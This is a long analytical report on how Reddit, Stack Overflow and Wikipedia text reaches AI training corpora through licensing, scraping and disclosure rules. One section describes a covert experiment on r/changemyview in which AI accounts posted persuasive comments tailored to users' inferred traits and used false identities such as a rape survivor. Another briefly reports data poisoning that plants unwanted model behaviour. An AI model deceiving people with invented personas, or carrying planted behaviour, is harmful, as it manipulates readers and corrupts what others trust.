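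The 8.5% figure comes from r/teenagers, where the detector flagged some comments as machine-written even before ChatGPT's release. La Cava and colleagues suggest that people were using older text generators. But the flagged comments had little punctuation and a lot of repetition, so the detector may have mistaken teenagers' own writing for machine text.

Reddit's voters did not seem to mind machine-written comments. The researchers compared the scores of machine-written and human comments in 102 combinations of forum and month. Scores differed consistently in 26 combinations, and the machine-written comments scored higher in 25 of those. Ten of the 26 were in a forum for relationship advice. A developer who uses votes to select good human writing could therefore end up selecting machine-written comments.

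The second row of the table shows that machine-written posts increased faster in informational forums than in hobby forums, but not the total increase in either. The same study found no such difference among comments, where its detectors were weakest. Neither Reddit study covers 2026, and no other estimate for the site this year appears to have been published. Across the web, the share of pages with AI text has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, so the older Reddit figures are probably too low now.

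The machine-written share is much higher among new Wikipedia articles than across the whole encyclopaedia, most of which people wrote before ChatGPT. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) used word frequencies to estimate an LLM influence of about 1% on articles in some categories. A developer that adds only articles created since its last download gets a higher proportion of machine-written text than one that downloads all of Wikipedia.

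### Bans and the people who enforce them

Stack Overflow banned answers written by ChatGPT on 5 December 2022, five days after the chatbot's release. Its moderators said the answers read well but were often wrong, and arrived faster than volunteers could check them.

In May 2023 the company told moderators across Stack Exchange to stop relying on AI detectors because it worried that moderators were suspending innocent people, especially newcomers. Many moderators replied that their private instructions were stricter than the public version and left them almost no way to enforce the ban on machine-written posts. They went on strike from June to August, and volunteers also paused a program that caught spam. The strike ended after the company and the moderators agreed on what evidence could justify removing an answer.

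The error rates for comments suggest that the company was right about the detectors of 2023, but it had no one else to do the checking. Less than a year later, it sold Google and OpenAI access to an archive that these volunteers had kept relatively clean.

#### What the bans did to questions and answers

Eighteen Stack Exchange communities had announced bans on generative AI by April 2023. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compared changes in 15 of them with changes in 85 matched communities that had no ban. An older detector flagged 3.6% of all answers in the period as machine-written. The rate fell sharply after a ban and rose slightly where there was none, so the bans seem to have worked to some extent.

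The number of questions rose by 13% after communities banned chatbot use, while the number of answers per question stayed about the same. The share of questions with an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, from about 16%. Both effects appeared only in communities outside science and technology. Ma and colleagues suggest that people there valued human replies more, but had to wait longer for them once contributors couldn't use a chatbot.

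The share of questions that got timely answers fell more than the number did. If a community had 100 questions a week before a ban, 16 would get an accepted answer within eight hours. After the ban it would have 113 questions, and 13% of them, or about 15, would get one that quickly, while more questions than before would not. Buyers of training data don't need answers within eight hours, so the extra questions and human answers probably matter more to them.

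These results cover only about four months, just after ChatGPT's release. They also conflict with a 2024 study by Wang and Zheng, cited by Ma and colleagues, which found that both questions and answers declined after the bans. But Stack Overflow dominated that study's sample, and people were leaving Stack Overflow for chatbots anyway. Ma and colleagues matched similar communities, which makes their study more persuasive about the smaller sites, but it doesn't show what a ban would do now that chatbots are much better.

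#### Wikipedia's rules

In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors let administrators quickly delete the worst AI-generated articles, identified by certain criteria, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*. Complaints about chatbot text kept growing, and on 20 March 2026 the editors adopted a general rule against using language models to write or rewrite articles, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

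Engadget's *Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles* describes two exceptions to the ban: editors may use a model to improve their own wording or to help with a translation, provided they check the result. German-language Wikipedia adopted a broader ban, supported by almost two thirds of voters, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. Rules have developed unevenly across the other language editions, as *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) notes, so the articles in a dataset labelled "Wikipedia" may not all have been written under the same rules.

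A high detector score is not enough for a speedy deletion on English Wikipedia. Volunteers look at the editor's other contributions and check whether the sources support the text, which takes much longer. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese report, describes an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. The German and French sources in its AI-written passage were real but irrelevant, and the French one was about a different creature.

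Wiki Education similarly runs the detector Pangram on its students' work because flagged text is likely to fail a check against the sources it cites, as its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* explains. For training data, knowing that a text is likely to fail this check is more useful than knowing who wrote it, because false claims with real footnotes are hard for developers to filter out.

#### Rules on Reddit

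Reddit mostly lets each forum decide how to handle AI-written posts. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2025) reports that 4% of almost 88,000 English-language forums had rules about AI in summer 2023, compared with 20% of the largest 1%. Fifteen moderators interviewed for the study said they looked for telltale phrases and odd patterns of posting. The work was slow, and they worried about accusing people wrongly. They also had no way of knowing how much they missed.

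### Posts planted for AI systems to read

Companies planted recommendations on Reddit before chatbots existed, but now they have another reason to do so. In 2024, 404 Media reported on ReplyGuy, a service that found relevant Reddit discussions and added AI-written replies mentioning a customer's product, partly to benefit from Reddit's high position in Google's results. In June 2025, the Financial Times reported that, according to advertising executives, brands were posting on Reddit to improve their chances of appearing in chatbots' answers. Huffman told the newspaper that people who want to show up in language models' answers can do it through Reddit.

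These reports are good evidence that marketers try to influence chatbots through Reddit, but poor evidence of how often they succeed, because firms that sell the service have a reason to exaggerate and the most successful posts go unnoticed. Some brands also post openly under their own names, and readers can judge those posts for themselves.

Wikipedia also attracts planted promotional text. In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), Sage Ross, the organisation's chief technology officer, explains that promoters once had to work hard to imitate an encyclopaedia's neutral tone. AI now does that for them, at a much larger scale. Chatbots also pick up new edits quickly, and Ross says that even obscure articles have become targets. These articles are attractive because few editors watch them and few other pages contradict them.

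#### Reddit's countermeasures

Reddit prohibits spam and vote manipulation, and it uses software and human review to remove suspicious accounts. In May 2025 Huffman announced that it would also work with outside companies to check that some accounts belonged to people, without collecting their names. Such a check can stop one person from running a thousand automated accounts, but it can't stop a company's employees from praising its products.

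In June 2025 Reddit began letting users hide posts and comments on their profiles, which probably also helped the marketers. The change protects people from harassment, but a reader who suspects an advertisement can no longer always check what else the account has recommended. When someone posts in a forum, its moderators can still see that person's history for a limited time. The planned login requirement won't do much to prevent planted posts, since anyone who plants one already needs an account.

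#### The University of Zurich experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich showed how hard planted text can be to notice. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They did not tell members or moderators, although the forum's rules required users to disclose AI-written comments.

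Some comments relied only on the text of the original post. For others, the researchers used a second model to guess the poster's age, gender, politics and other characteristics from their posting history, so that the reply could fit them. A third group came from a model the researchers had trained on arguments that had succeeded in the forum. Some accounts used false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor.

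Forum members award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that their comments earned deltas at three to six times the usual human rate. That comparison is weak because the human comments came from different people answering under different conditions. They also reported that nobody in the forum said they suspected the comments were AI-written, which is more relevant to data quality.

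The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 after the researchers told them about it. Reddit's systems had removed many of the accounts by then, but others had kept posting for months. Reddit called the experiment morally and legally wrong and threatened legal action. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish.

Google and OpenAI had contracts for Reddit's public posts during those months, so either company could have received an invented story of rape as licensed data. OpenAI had also compared its models' replies with human replies from the same forum to test how persuasive the models were.

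### Would people plant posts without the deals?

People plant posts on a site because it influences AI answers, and a site can have that influence without a licensing deal. Wikipedia attracts promoters although nobody needs to pay for permission to use it. Reddit says Perplexity cited its discussions heavily without a licence. Marketers were planting recommendations for Google users to find years before the first AI licensing deal.

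A licensing deal can strengthen the incentive to plant posts. OpenAI's live feed may bring a new post into an answer within minutes, whereas a scraper would have found it days later or not at all. If a contract leads a chatbot to show Reddit posts more often, each successful fake reaches more people. Publicity about the contracts presumably also helped marketing firms explain to their customers why Reddit mattered.

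Selling data gives a platform a reason to remove fake posts and money to pay people to do it. Reddit's advertising business gives it a similar reason, since companies that can promote themselves for free through planted posts have less need to buy ads.

On this evidence, being cited by AI systems does much more to attract promotional posts to a forum than being licensed. A good test would compare the number of promotional posts on two forums that AI systems cite equally often, only one of which has a licensing deal. Nobody seems to have done this, and it would be difficult because researchers would miss the most convincing fakes.

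### What machine-written and planted text does to later models

The best-known fear about machine text is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get worse over successive generations. They first lose rare cases in the data and eventually produce repetitive or meaningless text.

An example shows why rare cases disappear first. Suppose one document in 1,000 is about a particular dialect, and a model generates 1,000 documents, each with the same 1-in-1,000 chance of being about it. The chance that none of them is about the dialect is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If that happens and the next model learns only from those documents, neither it nor any later model can recover the dialect.

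In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next on its output, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The models deteriorated much less when the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each round's training data.

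Developers don't normally throw away their human text, so later work asked what happens if each generation adds machine text to everything that came before. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), worked this out for linear regression, a simple statistical model. Call the first model's error E. If each generation replaces the data, the error after n generations is nE, which grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the batch from generation i is only one part in i of the total, and its contribution to the error shrinks with the square of that share:

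E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < (π²/6)E ≈ 1.64E

The error therefore stays below 1.65 times its starting value, however many generations follow. In experiments, small language models and image generators also avoided collapse when the data accumulated.

However, *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Dohmatob and colleagues, found that even a small fixed proportion of machine text can stop a model from improving as its corpus grows. The two results are compatible, because a model's error can stay within a limit and still be higher than it would be with human text alone.

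Developers now also add machine text on purpose. Kang and colleagues, in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), found that a mixture of one third rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text could make training several times faster. Those developers know which text is synthetic and can choose how much to include. But a chatbot answer on Reddit looks like a person's account of their own experience, and the developer may count it as one unless the platform has kept some record of its origin.

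A licensed archive in which a few per cent of answers come from chatbots is therefore unlikely to cause total collapse. Most of Reddit's archive predates ChatGPT, and developers can keep training on that older text. The risk is greater for recent subjects, for which no older human text exists. If members answer most questions about a program released in 2027 by pasting in a chatbot's guesses, the next model may learn those guesses as facts. *WETBench* (2025) raises a similar concern about undetected machine text on Wikipedia, because so many developers train on the site.

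Planted posts can do damage in much smaller numbers, because whoever writes them chooses the subject. In October 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that a small number of poisoned documents could give a model an unwanted behaviour. Larger models, trained on far more text, needed only about as many as small ones. A corpus is therefore not safe just because a low percentage of its text is planted. The researchers tested a fairly harmless behaviour, however, and their result doesn't show that ordinary marketing posts have a similar effect.

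## What is known about where licensed data came from

A developer that wants to keep planted posts out of its corpus needs to know who wrote each post, when, and how it arrived. A licensing deal helps because the platform has kept records of its members' posts for years and can share them with the developer. People outside the two companies learn very little from the deal, and under the EU's disclosure rules they can end up knowing less about licensed text than about scraped text.

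### One comment on its way into a model

Suppose a Reddit user called windy_camper comments in March 2025 that her new tent collapsed in a storm. The next day she edits the comment to add that she had forgotten half the guy ropes. The comment gets about 200 upvotes, and Reddit delivers it to a developer under contract.

| Stage | What the record holds | What drops out | Who can see the record |
|---|---|---|---|
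| Posting | Text, username, forum, time | Her real name, and whether she ever owned the tent | Everyone |
| Editing | New text, time of the last edit | The original wording | Everyone |
| Voting | Approximate net score | Who voted, and why | Everyone |
| Delivery | Presumably the same fields, with an ID for the comment | Reddit's private account data, such as internet addresses | Reddit and the buyer |
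| Filtering | Whatever the developer keeps | Often the username and score | The developer |
| Mixing | How much of the corpus comes from Reddit | Often the ID of each comment | The developer |
| Training | Which texts the model processed, if the developer keeps logs | Any link between the comment and the finished model | The developer, at best |

Edits can leave a buyer with conflicting versions of the same comment. Reddit shows when somebody last changed a comment but doesn't publish earlier versions. If a commenter first blames a tent and later corrects the comment to blame the tent's owner, a buyer with a live feed could receive the original within minutes and the corrected text in its next quarterly file. The buyer would need the comment's ID to match the two versions. Stack Overflow publishes every version of an answer, so anybody can check what changed.

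Developers discard most of the record of where licensed data came from, usually for sensible reasons. A model learns from text, so a developer may use comments' scores to select good ones and then discard the scores. Removing usernames protects privacy to some extent, but it rarely makes posts anonymous under EU law, as Oh and colleagues explain. A developer that removes them loses its best link to the people who wrote the posts and probably still has to comply with privacy law.

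A post's date can also matter legally, because Stack Overflow has used three versions of its Creative Commons licence and the date determines which one applies. A developer that records only "Stack Overflow" as the source can't tell which version covers a given post.

### What a contract adds

A scraped copy of a post often starts out with less information than a licensed one. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers train on, records when its crawler visited a page, which can be years after someone wrote the text. A Reddit comment might also reach a corpus through a website that reposts threads without usernames or dates. A licensed feed can deliver the text, time, forum and score as separate fields, so the developer doesn't have to extract them from a web page.

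The contract also gives the developer continuing contact with the supplier. If Reddit discovers that a marketing firm has been running hundreds of accounts, it can tell its buyers which posts to drop, whereas a scraper would not be told. It is not publicly known whether the contracts require such warnings. In a September 2024 post, *Ongoing community data protection*, Stack Overflow offered buyers similar advantages, including feeds that leave out unhelpful content and lower legal risk.

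Even a complete record identifies only the account, not the person behind it. The University of Zurich's AI-written comments on r/changemyview had accurate usernames, timestamps and scores, but the personal experiences they described were invented. Reddit has better evidence of who is behind an account than the companies that buy its data, but privacy is a good reason not to share it.

A contract may not give permission for all the text it covers, because users can only license what they own. People paste song lyrics and whole newspaper articles into Reddit posts. The user agreement has them promise that they have the right to do so, but if that's false, Reddit gets no rights to the pasted text and has none to pass on to Google. When users did write the text themselves, the permission comes from terms of service that many never read.

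A licence gives the developer a better record of where its data came from than scraping would, but outsiders can check very little of it because the contracts are secret. They don't know which fields buyers receive, or whether anyone audits how buyers handle them. The free copies that platforms have been closing off were easier to check. Anyone could download a Stack Exchange data dump, see what it contained on a given date and compare it with somebody else's copy.

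### When a user deletes a post after delivery

In its complaint against Anthropic, Reddit described a "Compliance API" that automatically notifies licensees when a user deletes something. A licensee that acts on the notice can remove a deleted comment from its search index the same day.

Removing the comment from the training files takes more work, since by then the developer may have the raw delivery, a cleaned version and perhaps a paraphrase written by another model. A notice that identifies the comment by its ID works only if the developer has kept the ID. If the comment arrived both from Reddit and from a website that had reposted the thread, the developer may have kept the reposted copy when removing duplicates. Reddit's notice might then lead the developer to delete the licensed copy and leave the same words in the corpus.

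Cleaning the files doesn't change a model already trained on them. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, after each batch of text, and every adjustment depends on the earlier ones. This makes a text's effect difficult to remove, as a toy model with a single weight shows. Each text moves the weight halfway towards that text's target. The weight starts at 0, the comment's target is 4, and a later text's target is 10.

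- With the comment, the weight goes from 0 to 2, then to 6.
- Without it, the weight goes from 0 to 5.

A developer can't undo the comment's effect by subtracting the 2 it added from the final weight of 6. That gives 4, but a model never trained on the comment would have ended at 5. The later text moved the weight less because the comment had already moved it part of the way. In a real model, billions of weights change over trillions of later tokens, and nobody can work out the correction this way.

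The only certain way to remove a deleted comment's influence from a model is to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive to do for each deletion. In 2021 Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the training data among several models and combining their answers, so that the developer would retrain only the model that had seen the deleted item. This costs less, but models that each learn from a fraction of the data usually perform worse.

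Other methods adjust the finished model until it no longer reproduces the unwanted text, but they may only hide it. Zhang and colleagues tested several in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). Models treated with methods designed to preserve their other abilities still had about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Storing the models' weights less precisely, a routine way to save memory, raised the figure to 83%.

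The practical harm is small for a single comment about a tent. A model rarely memorises a passage that appears only once in its training data, and a developer can block word-for-word copies of a known text in the output. Widely copied posts are a more serious problem because models memorise repeated text much more readily, and people are more likely to copy a post that its author badly wants to withdraw.

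Stack Overflow described a much stronger obligation in its September 2024 post. It wrote that loss of access to its data was "retroactive" and that partners must then retrain their models without it. This obligation applies to the end of a contract, not to an individual member's deletion. The company gave no deadline and did not say whether partners would have to withdraw their old models. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because a former partner could keep using an old data dump under its irrevocable licence, and Stack Overflow would have trouble proving which copy a model was trained on. No developer appears to have announced such a retraining.

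### Whether chatbots credit the right source

The Creative Commons licences on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia require people who share the text to credit its authors, link to the licence and indicate any changes. Wikipedia accepts a link to the article as credit, because the article's public history lists everyone who edited it. Stack Overflow has long asked for a link to the question, the author's name and a link to the author's profile. A chatbot that links to a Stack Overflow thread without naming anyone therefore credits the site more than the person who wrote the answer.

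The licensing deals provide for credit for displayed answers, but a model answering from training alone has no record of which texts shaped its answer. If a user asks for a source, the model may give a plausible but wrong one. Often there is no single correct source, since thousands of people may have explained the same error message.

Researchers can search for copied passages if they have the training corpus. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds passages in the training data of the institute's open models that match an answer word for word. A match shows where the words appeared in that data, but it doesn't prove that the model learned them from that passage. Outsiders can't do this for Google's or OpenAI's models because the companies keep their corpora private.

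Fetching a page doesn't guarantee correct credit either. In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang tested four AI search engines and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences in the engines' answers. About a quarter of the citations didn't support the sentence beside them. In March 2025 Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly, and licensing deals with publishers didn't guarantee accurate citations.

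Current systems probably do better than those. But forum threads are harder to credit correctly than news articles because one page contains many authors. A chatbot can link to the right thread and still present a joke from a reply as the original poster's recommendation. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on Reddit or Stack Overflow posts, so it is unclear whether AI developers with licenses credit contributors more accurately than those without.

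### What developers must publish in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data on a standard form. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers were given two more years for models already on the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

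How much a developer must disclose depends on how it got the data. For scraped text, the FAQ describes a list of the top 10% of domains. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks for only limited information about licensed data, because the rightsholders "are parties to the licensing agreements". Developers state on the template whether they have commercial licences and whether those licences cover text, images, video or audio.

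This reasoning works for a newspaper that owns its articles, but not for Reddit, whose users own the copyright in their posts and aren't parties to its contracts. Windy_camper owns the copyright in her comment, but she can't learn from the form whether a developer trained a model on it under Reddit's contract.

Under this rule, a developer that scraped large amounts of Reddit would have to list the site, since it would almost certainly be among the top 10% of domains by volume, but a developer that received the same posts through a licensed feed would not have to name Reddit anywhere. The mandatory part of the form excludes display use because the notice covers only data from which a model learns.

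The Commission justifies limiting disclosure on the grounds that developers have trade secrets to protect. That is a fair reason not to publish prices or the exact mix of a corpus, but a weaker one for not naming Reddit or Stack Overflow, since Google and OpenAI announced those partnerships themselves. Naming them would mainly reveal which models had used the data.

#### Three developers' summaries

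None of the communities with reported licensing deals appears in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, or Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* mentions commercially licensed data but does not name the sources.

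| Developer | Commercially licensed data? | Large dataset named | Closest description of a community |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Other" | Common Crawl | "community and general-interest sites" |
| Anthropic | Yes, text and images | Common Crawl | "text-based reference sites" |
| Google | Yes, according to the model card | None | None |

OpenAI said it answered "Other" because its partnerships may include the right to display content, or access to non-public material such as archives and metadata. It added that it does not pursue partnerships "solely for access to publicly available data". Reddit's posts are public, so OpenAI may not regard its Reddit contract as a licence to train on them. That would resemble Google's position that it never needed such a licence. It is still unclear whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on Reddit's feed, scraped copies, both or neither.

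OpenAI says its crawling ran from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, although the company was founded in December 2015. Someone else presumably collected the oldest pages, but OpenAI doesn't say who.

Google says the sites it crawled belong to the "educational, government, legal, and research sectors", which do not obviously include Reddit. Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge cut-off is January 2025, about a year after Reddit signed its first contracts, so the corpus could include licensed posts.

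Anthropic has no known contract with Reddit, which is suing it for scraping. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin uses the case as an example in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Its researchers found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's public summary. They reported in August that no developer had named the websites it crawled.

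The Commission's wording may be part of the problem. The Commission asks in its notice for a list of domain names "in a summarized narrative form", which a developer could take as permission to describe kinds of site. But a footnote specifies domain names such as "example.com", and the FAQ also refers to a list, so the researchers' reading that developers should give actual names is more convincing.

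Better disclosure of domains would still leave a lot out. Maynard compares the filings in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* and points out that nobody audits the answers. He also notes that a developer that trained mostly on licensed data ticks the same box as one that used a single licensed dataset.

#### More summaries, but few details

The law has at least led more developers to publish summaries of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports finding only five summaries by 12 January 2026. In March there were still none from OpenAI, Google or xAI, according to the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026). By early December the AI Accountability Lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*,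 listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models that seemed to need one but had none.

The tracker's researchers grade the summaries for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 got a D+ for usefulness, Gemini 3 Pro got a C, and Apertus, a Swiss open model, got an A+. The grades reflect the researchers' own view of what a good summary should contain, but the gap suggests that a developer can write an informative summary using the form.

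The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including some that had not published the form. In October, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to a Commission consultation, still called for best practices to implement the disclosure duty.

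### California's law

California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It is meant to help consumers compare AI systems and decide how far to trust them, according to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025). Developers must publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the "sources or owners" and whether the developer bought or licensed any of the data. As written, the law is more useful than the EU form for tracing which communities licensed their data, because its requirement to disclose sources also covers licensed data.

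California's AB 2013 has weak means of making developers describe their training data in detail. It requires a "high-level" summary but does not define the term, and it contains no compliance mechanism, according to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). Mondaq reports that the law sets no specific penalty, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published documents by the deadline, in varying detail. Goodwin (2026), a law firm, describes OpenAI's document as a short summary and expects other developers to base their disclosures on these early examples.

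Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn California's law just before it took effect. A federal judge refused to block the law, according to *California's Data Transparency Law*, a guide from the training company AI CERTs. Until a court decides how much detail the law's term "high-level" requires, a developer can write that some of its data came from "partners" and argue that it has disclosed its sources.

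## Whose writing licensed corpora contain and leave out

Developers publish little about which communities are in their corpora, but anyone can see which platforms sell access and, roughly, who writes on them. The deals can make a corpus less diverse because buyers sign with a few large platforms, sites without a deal block crawlers, and the contributors who leave a platform may differ from those who stay.

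### Who writes on the large platforms

Reddit, Stack Overflow and Wikipedia all let people contribute without giving their age, sex or country. Most of what is known about their members comes from surveys, which describe users as a whole better than the users who write.

In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey of American adults, 44% of those under 30 said they used Reddit, compared with 3% of those aged 65 or over, and 27% of men said they did, compared with 17% of women. In 2025 a little under half of Reddit's daily users were in the United States, although the great majority of its posts are in English.

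In Stack Overflow's 2022 developer survey, the last in which it asked respondents their sex, about 92% were men and 5% were women. The United States had the most respondents in the 2024 survey, about a fifth, followed by Germany and India. The largest age group was 25 to 34. The Wikimedia Foundation's surveys in recent years have put women at 10% to 15% of Wikipedia editors. Hindi Wikipedia has fewer than 200,000 articles, compared with more than 7 million in the English edition, although several hundred million people speak Hindi.

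A developer that licenses Reddit and Stack Overflow gets a disproportionate amount of writing by younger men who use English. The data still covers subjects that matter to other groups, because Reddit has large forums about pregnancy and about life in Indian cities. But a small forum gives a model fewer examples to learn from, and outsiders may have written some of them.

### What moderators remove

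Volunteer moderators filter this writing before a buyer selects any of it. Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022), in *All That's Happening behind the Scenes*, obtained private moderation logs, mostly from 2020, for 126 Reddit forums. On an average day, moderators and their bots removed about 6,000 comments and 3,500 posts from these forums, and bots made about three quarters of the removals. Based on the forums' average activity, these removals amounted to roughly 7% of new comments but more than a third of new posts.

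Human moderators approved about 1,160 posts a day, presumably including some that a bot had removed by mistake, so fewer posts were lost in the end than were first removed. The sample is unusual because two thirds of the forums already published their logs, and these tended to cover niche subjects such as cryptocurrency or to have members who disliked censorship. The rest were the 42 forums that agreed to take part out of 400 selected at random.

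Much of what moderators remove is spam, which has little value in a corpus. Other removals make the text more reliable but less varied. AskHistorians deletes short answers without sources and does not accept personal anecdotes as answers, so its moderators may keep a student's answer based on two books about an event but remove a comment from someone who lived through it. Many forums also use a bot to remove posts from new accounts, which stops some newcomers as well as spammers.

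Stack Overflow and Wikipedia also restrict what contributors can post. Stack Overflow closes questions that ask for opinions, such as which programming library is best. Wikipedia requires published sources, so its coverage is thin where journalists and scholars have written little. Only about a fifth of the biographies on English Wikipedia are of women.

### Communities without a known deal

Buyers have good reasons to prefer large sellers. At the earlier rough estimate of four cents per new Reddit post or comment, a forum that gains 100,000 posts a year would earn about $4,000, which might not pay for a lawyer to read the contract. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) maps 78 deals of all kinds, including those with news publishers, and describes a relatively concentrated market.

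American companies run Reddit, Stack Overflow, Tumblr and WordPress.com. No similar licensing deal appears to be public for a large forum or question-and-answer site in Hindi, Arabic, Indonesian or Swahili, though companies can keep such contracts secret. Wikimedia Enterprise covers hundreds of languages, but its articles were already free.

Licensed corpora also seem to leave out small independent forums about one illness or one make of tractor. They seem to leave out Lemmy, the network that some Reddit protesters joined, because different volunteers run its servers and nobody could sell access to all of them. In many countries people ask for advice in WhatsApp and Facebook groups, which neither a web crawler nor a Reddit licence reaches.

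A developer that has no licensing deal with an open forum may still get its text by scraping it. For Swahili speakers, the shortage of public writing in Swahili is probably a bigger problem than the shortage of licensing deals.

#### When the people who leave are unusual

Contributors' departures can change the makeup of a corpus while barely affecting its size. Suppose 1,000 people answer questions on a site and 20 of them know an old accounting program. If 15 of those 20 leave, the site loses 1.5% of its contributors but 75% of those who know the program. On Unsplash, photographers with more unusual subjects supplied a smaller share of uploads after the dataset's release. Nobody appears to have checked whether the people who left Reddit or Stack Overflow over the deals differed from the rest in age, sex, country or subject.

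### How far websites have closed to crawlers

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), the usual baseline for measuring closure, is an audit of 14,000 of the web domains behind three widely used corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Nearly 4,000 were chosen because they supplied the most text, and the rest were a random sample. The researchers used the Wayback Machine to collect each site's robots.txt file and terms of service for every month from January 2016 to April 2024.

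| Share of tokens from sites that fully block at least one AI-related crawler | About a year earlier | April 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All three corpora | About 1% | 5–7% |
| The largest sites | Under 3% | 20–33% |
| News sites among the largest | 3% | Nearly 45% |

News sites, forums and social media accounted for most of the increase. Longpre and colleagues warned that obeying the blocks would shift corpora towards company websites, online shops and older text. They also found that about 45% of C4's tokens came from sites whose terms of service restrict crawling or AI use, but crawlers rarely follow such terms.

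The figures in the table are upper estimates of what any one developer loses, because a site counts as restricted if it blocks even one organisation on the researchers' list. Sites with 25.9% of the tokens from C4's largest domains blocked OpenAI's crawlers, compared with 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta's. About 4.5% of sites mistakenly blocked crawler names that Anthropic does not recognise and left its real crawler unblocked.

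Later measurements cover different sets of sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) uses robots.txt files collected from the million most visited sites in September 2025. Lawenda's *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) uses a crawl of 3.4 million sites in five European countries, conducted in October 2026. A month later, AnswerIndex, a small tracker, checked the 10,000 most popular sites for its *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026).

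| Sites | Date | Signal counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Thousand most visited (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | September 2025 | Block on OpenAI's training crawler | 25.2% |
| Million most visited (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | September 2025 | Block on OpenAI's training crawler | 10.6% |
| 10,000 most popular, if the file was readable (AnswerIndex) | November 2026 | Block on OpenAI's training crawler | 16.8% |
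| Czech sites (Lawenda) | October 2026 | Any opt-out from AI training | 3.82% |
| German sites (Lawenda) | October 2026 | Any opt-out from AI training | 0.70% |

Most of the variation in opt-out rates comes from site popularity. In Germany, 31.3% of sites in the global top 10,000 opt out, compared with well under 1% of ordinary sites. There is little sign that the steep rise of 2023 has continued once popularity is taken into account. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) summarises earlier research that also found a surge followed by slower growth, along with a small but growing number of sites that explicitly allow AI crawlers.

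The counts also depend on how blocking is measured. AnswerIndex first reported that 25.2% of sites blocked OpenAI's crawler, because it had counted 715 sites that denied access to their robots.txt file as blocking all crawlers. Under the robots.txt standard, no rules apply when access to the file is denied. The corrected figure was a third lower.

#### When a platform opts out for its users

An opt-out from AI training is often the decision of a software company rather than the person who wrote the text. In August or September 2026, Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops, apparently added a line to its customers' robots.txt files that allows search but disallows AI training. Lawenda found the line on about 60% of the Czech shops that use Shoptet and estimated that the Czech opt-out rate would be 0.84% without it. Where owners have to turn on an opt-out themselves, at most 2.1% had done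 so.

Lawenda also tested how much researchers miss when they take their list of sites from the web archive Common Crawl. In a random sample of 10,000 registered Slovak domains, 4.30% of the reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% of those on Common Crawl's list. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so a site that blocks its crawler rarely gets onto the list. Studies that start from Common Crawl, including the 2024 audit, will therefore tend to undercount sites that opt out.

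#### Reliable news sites close first

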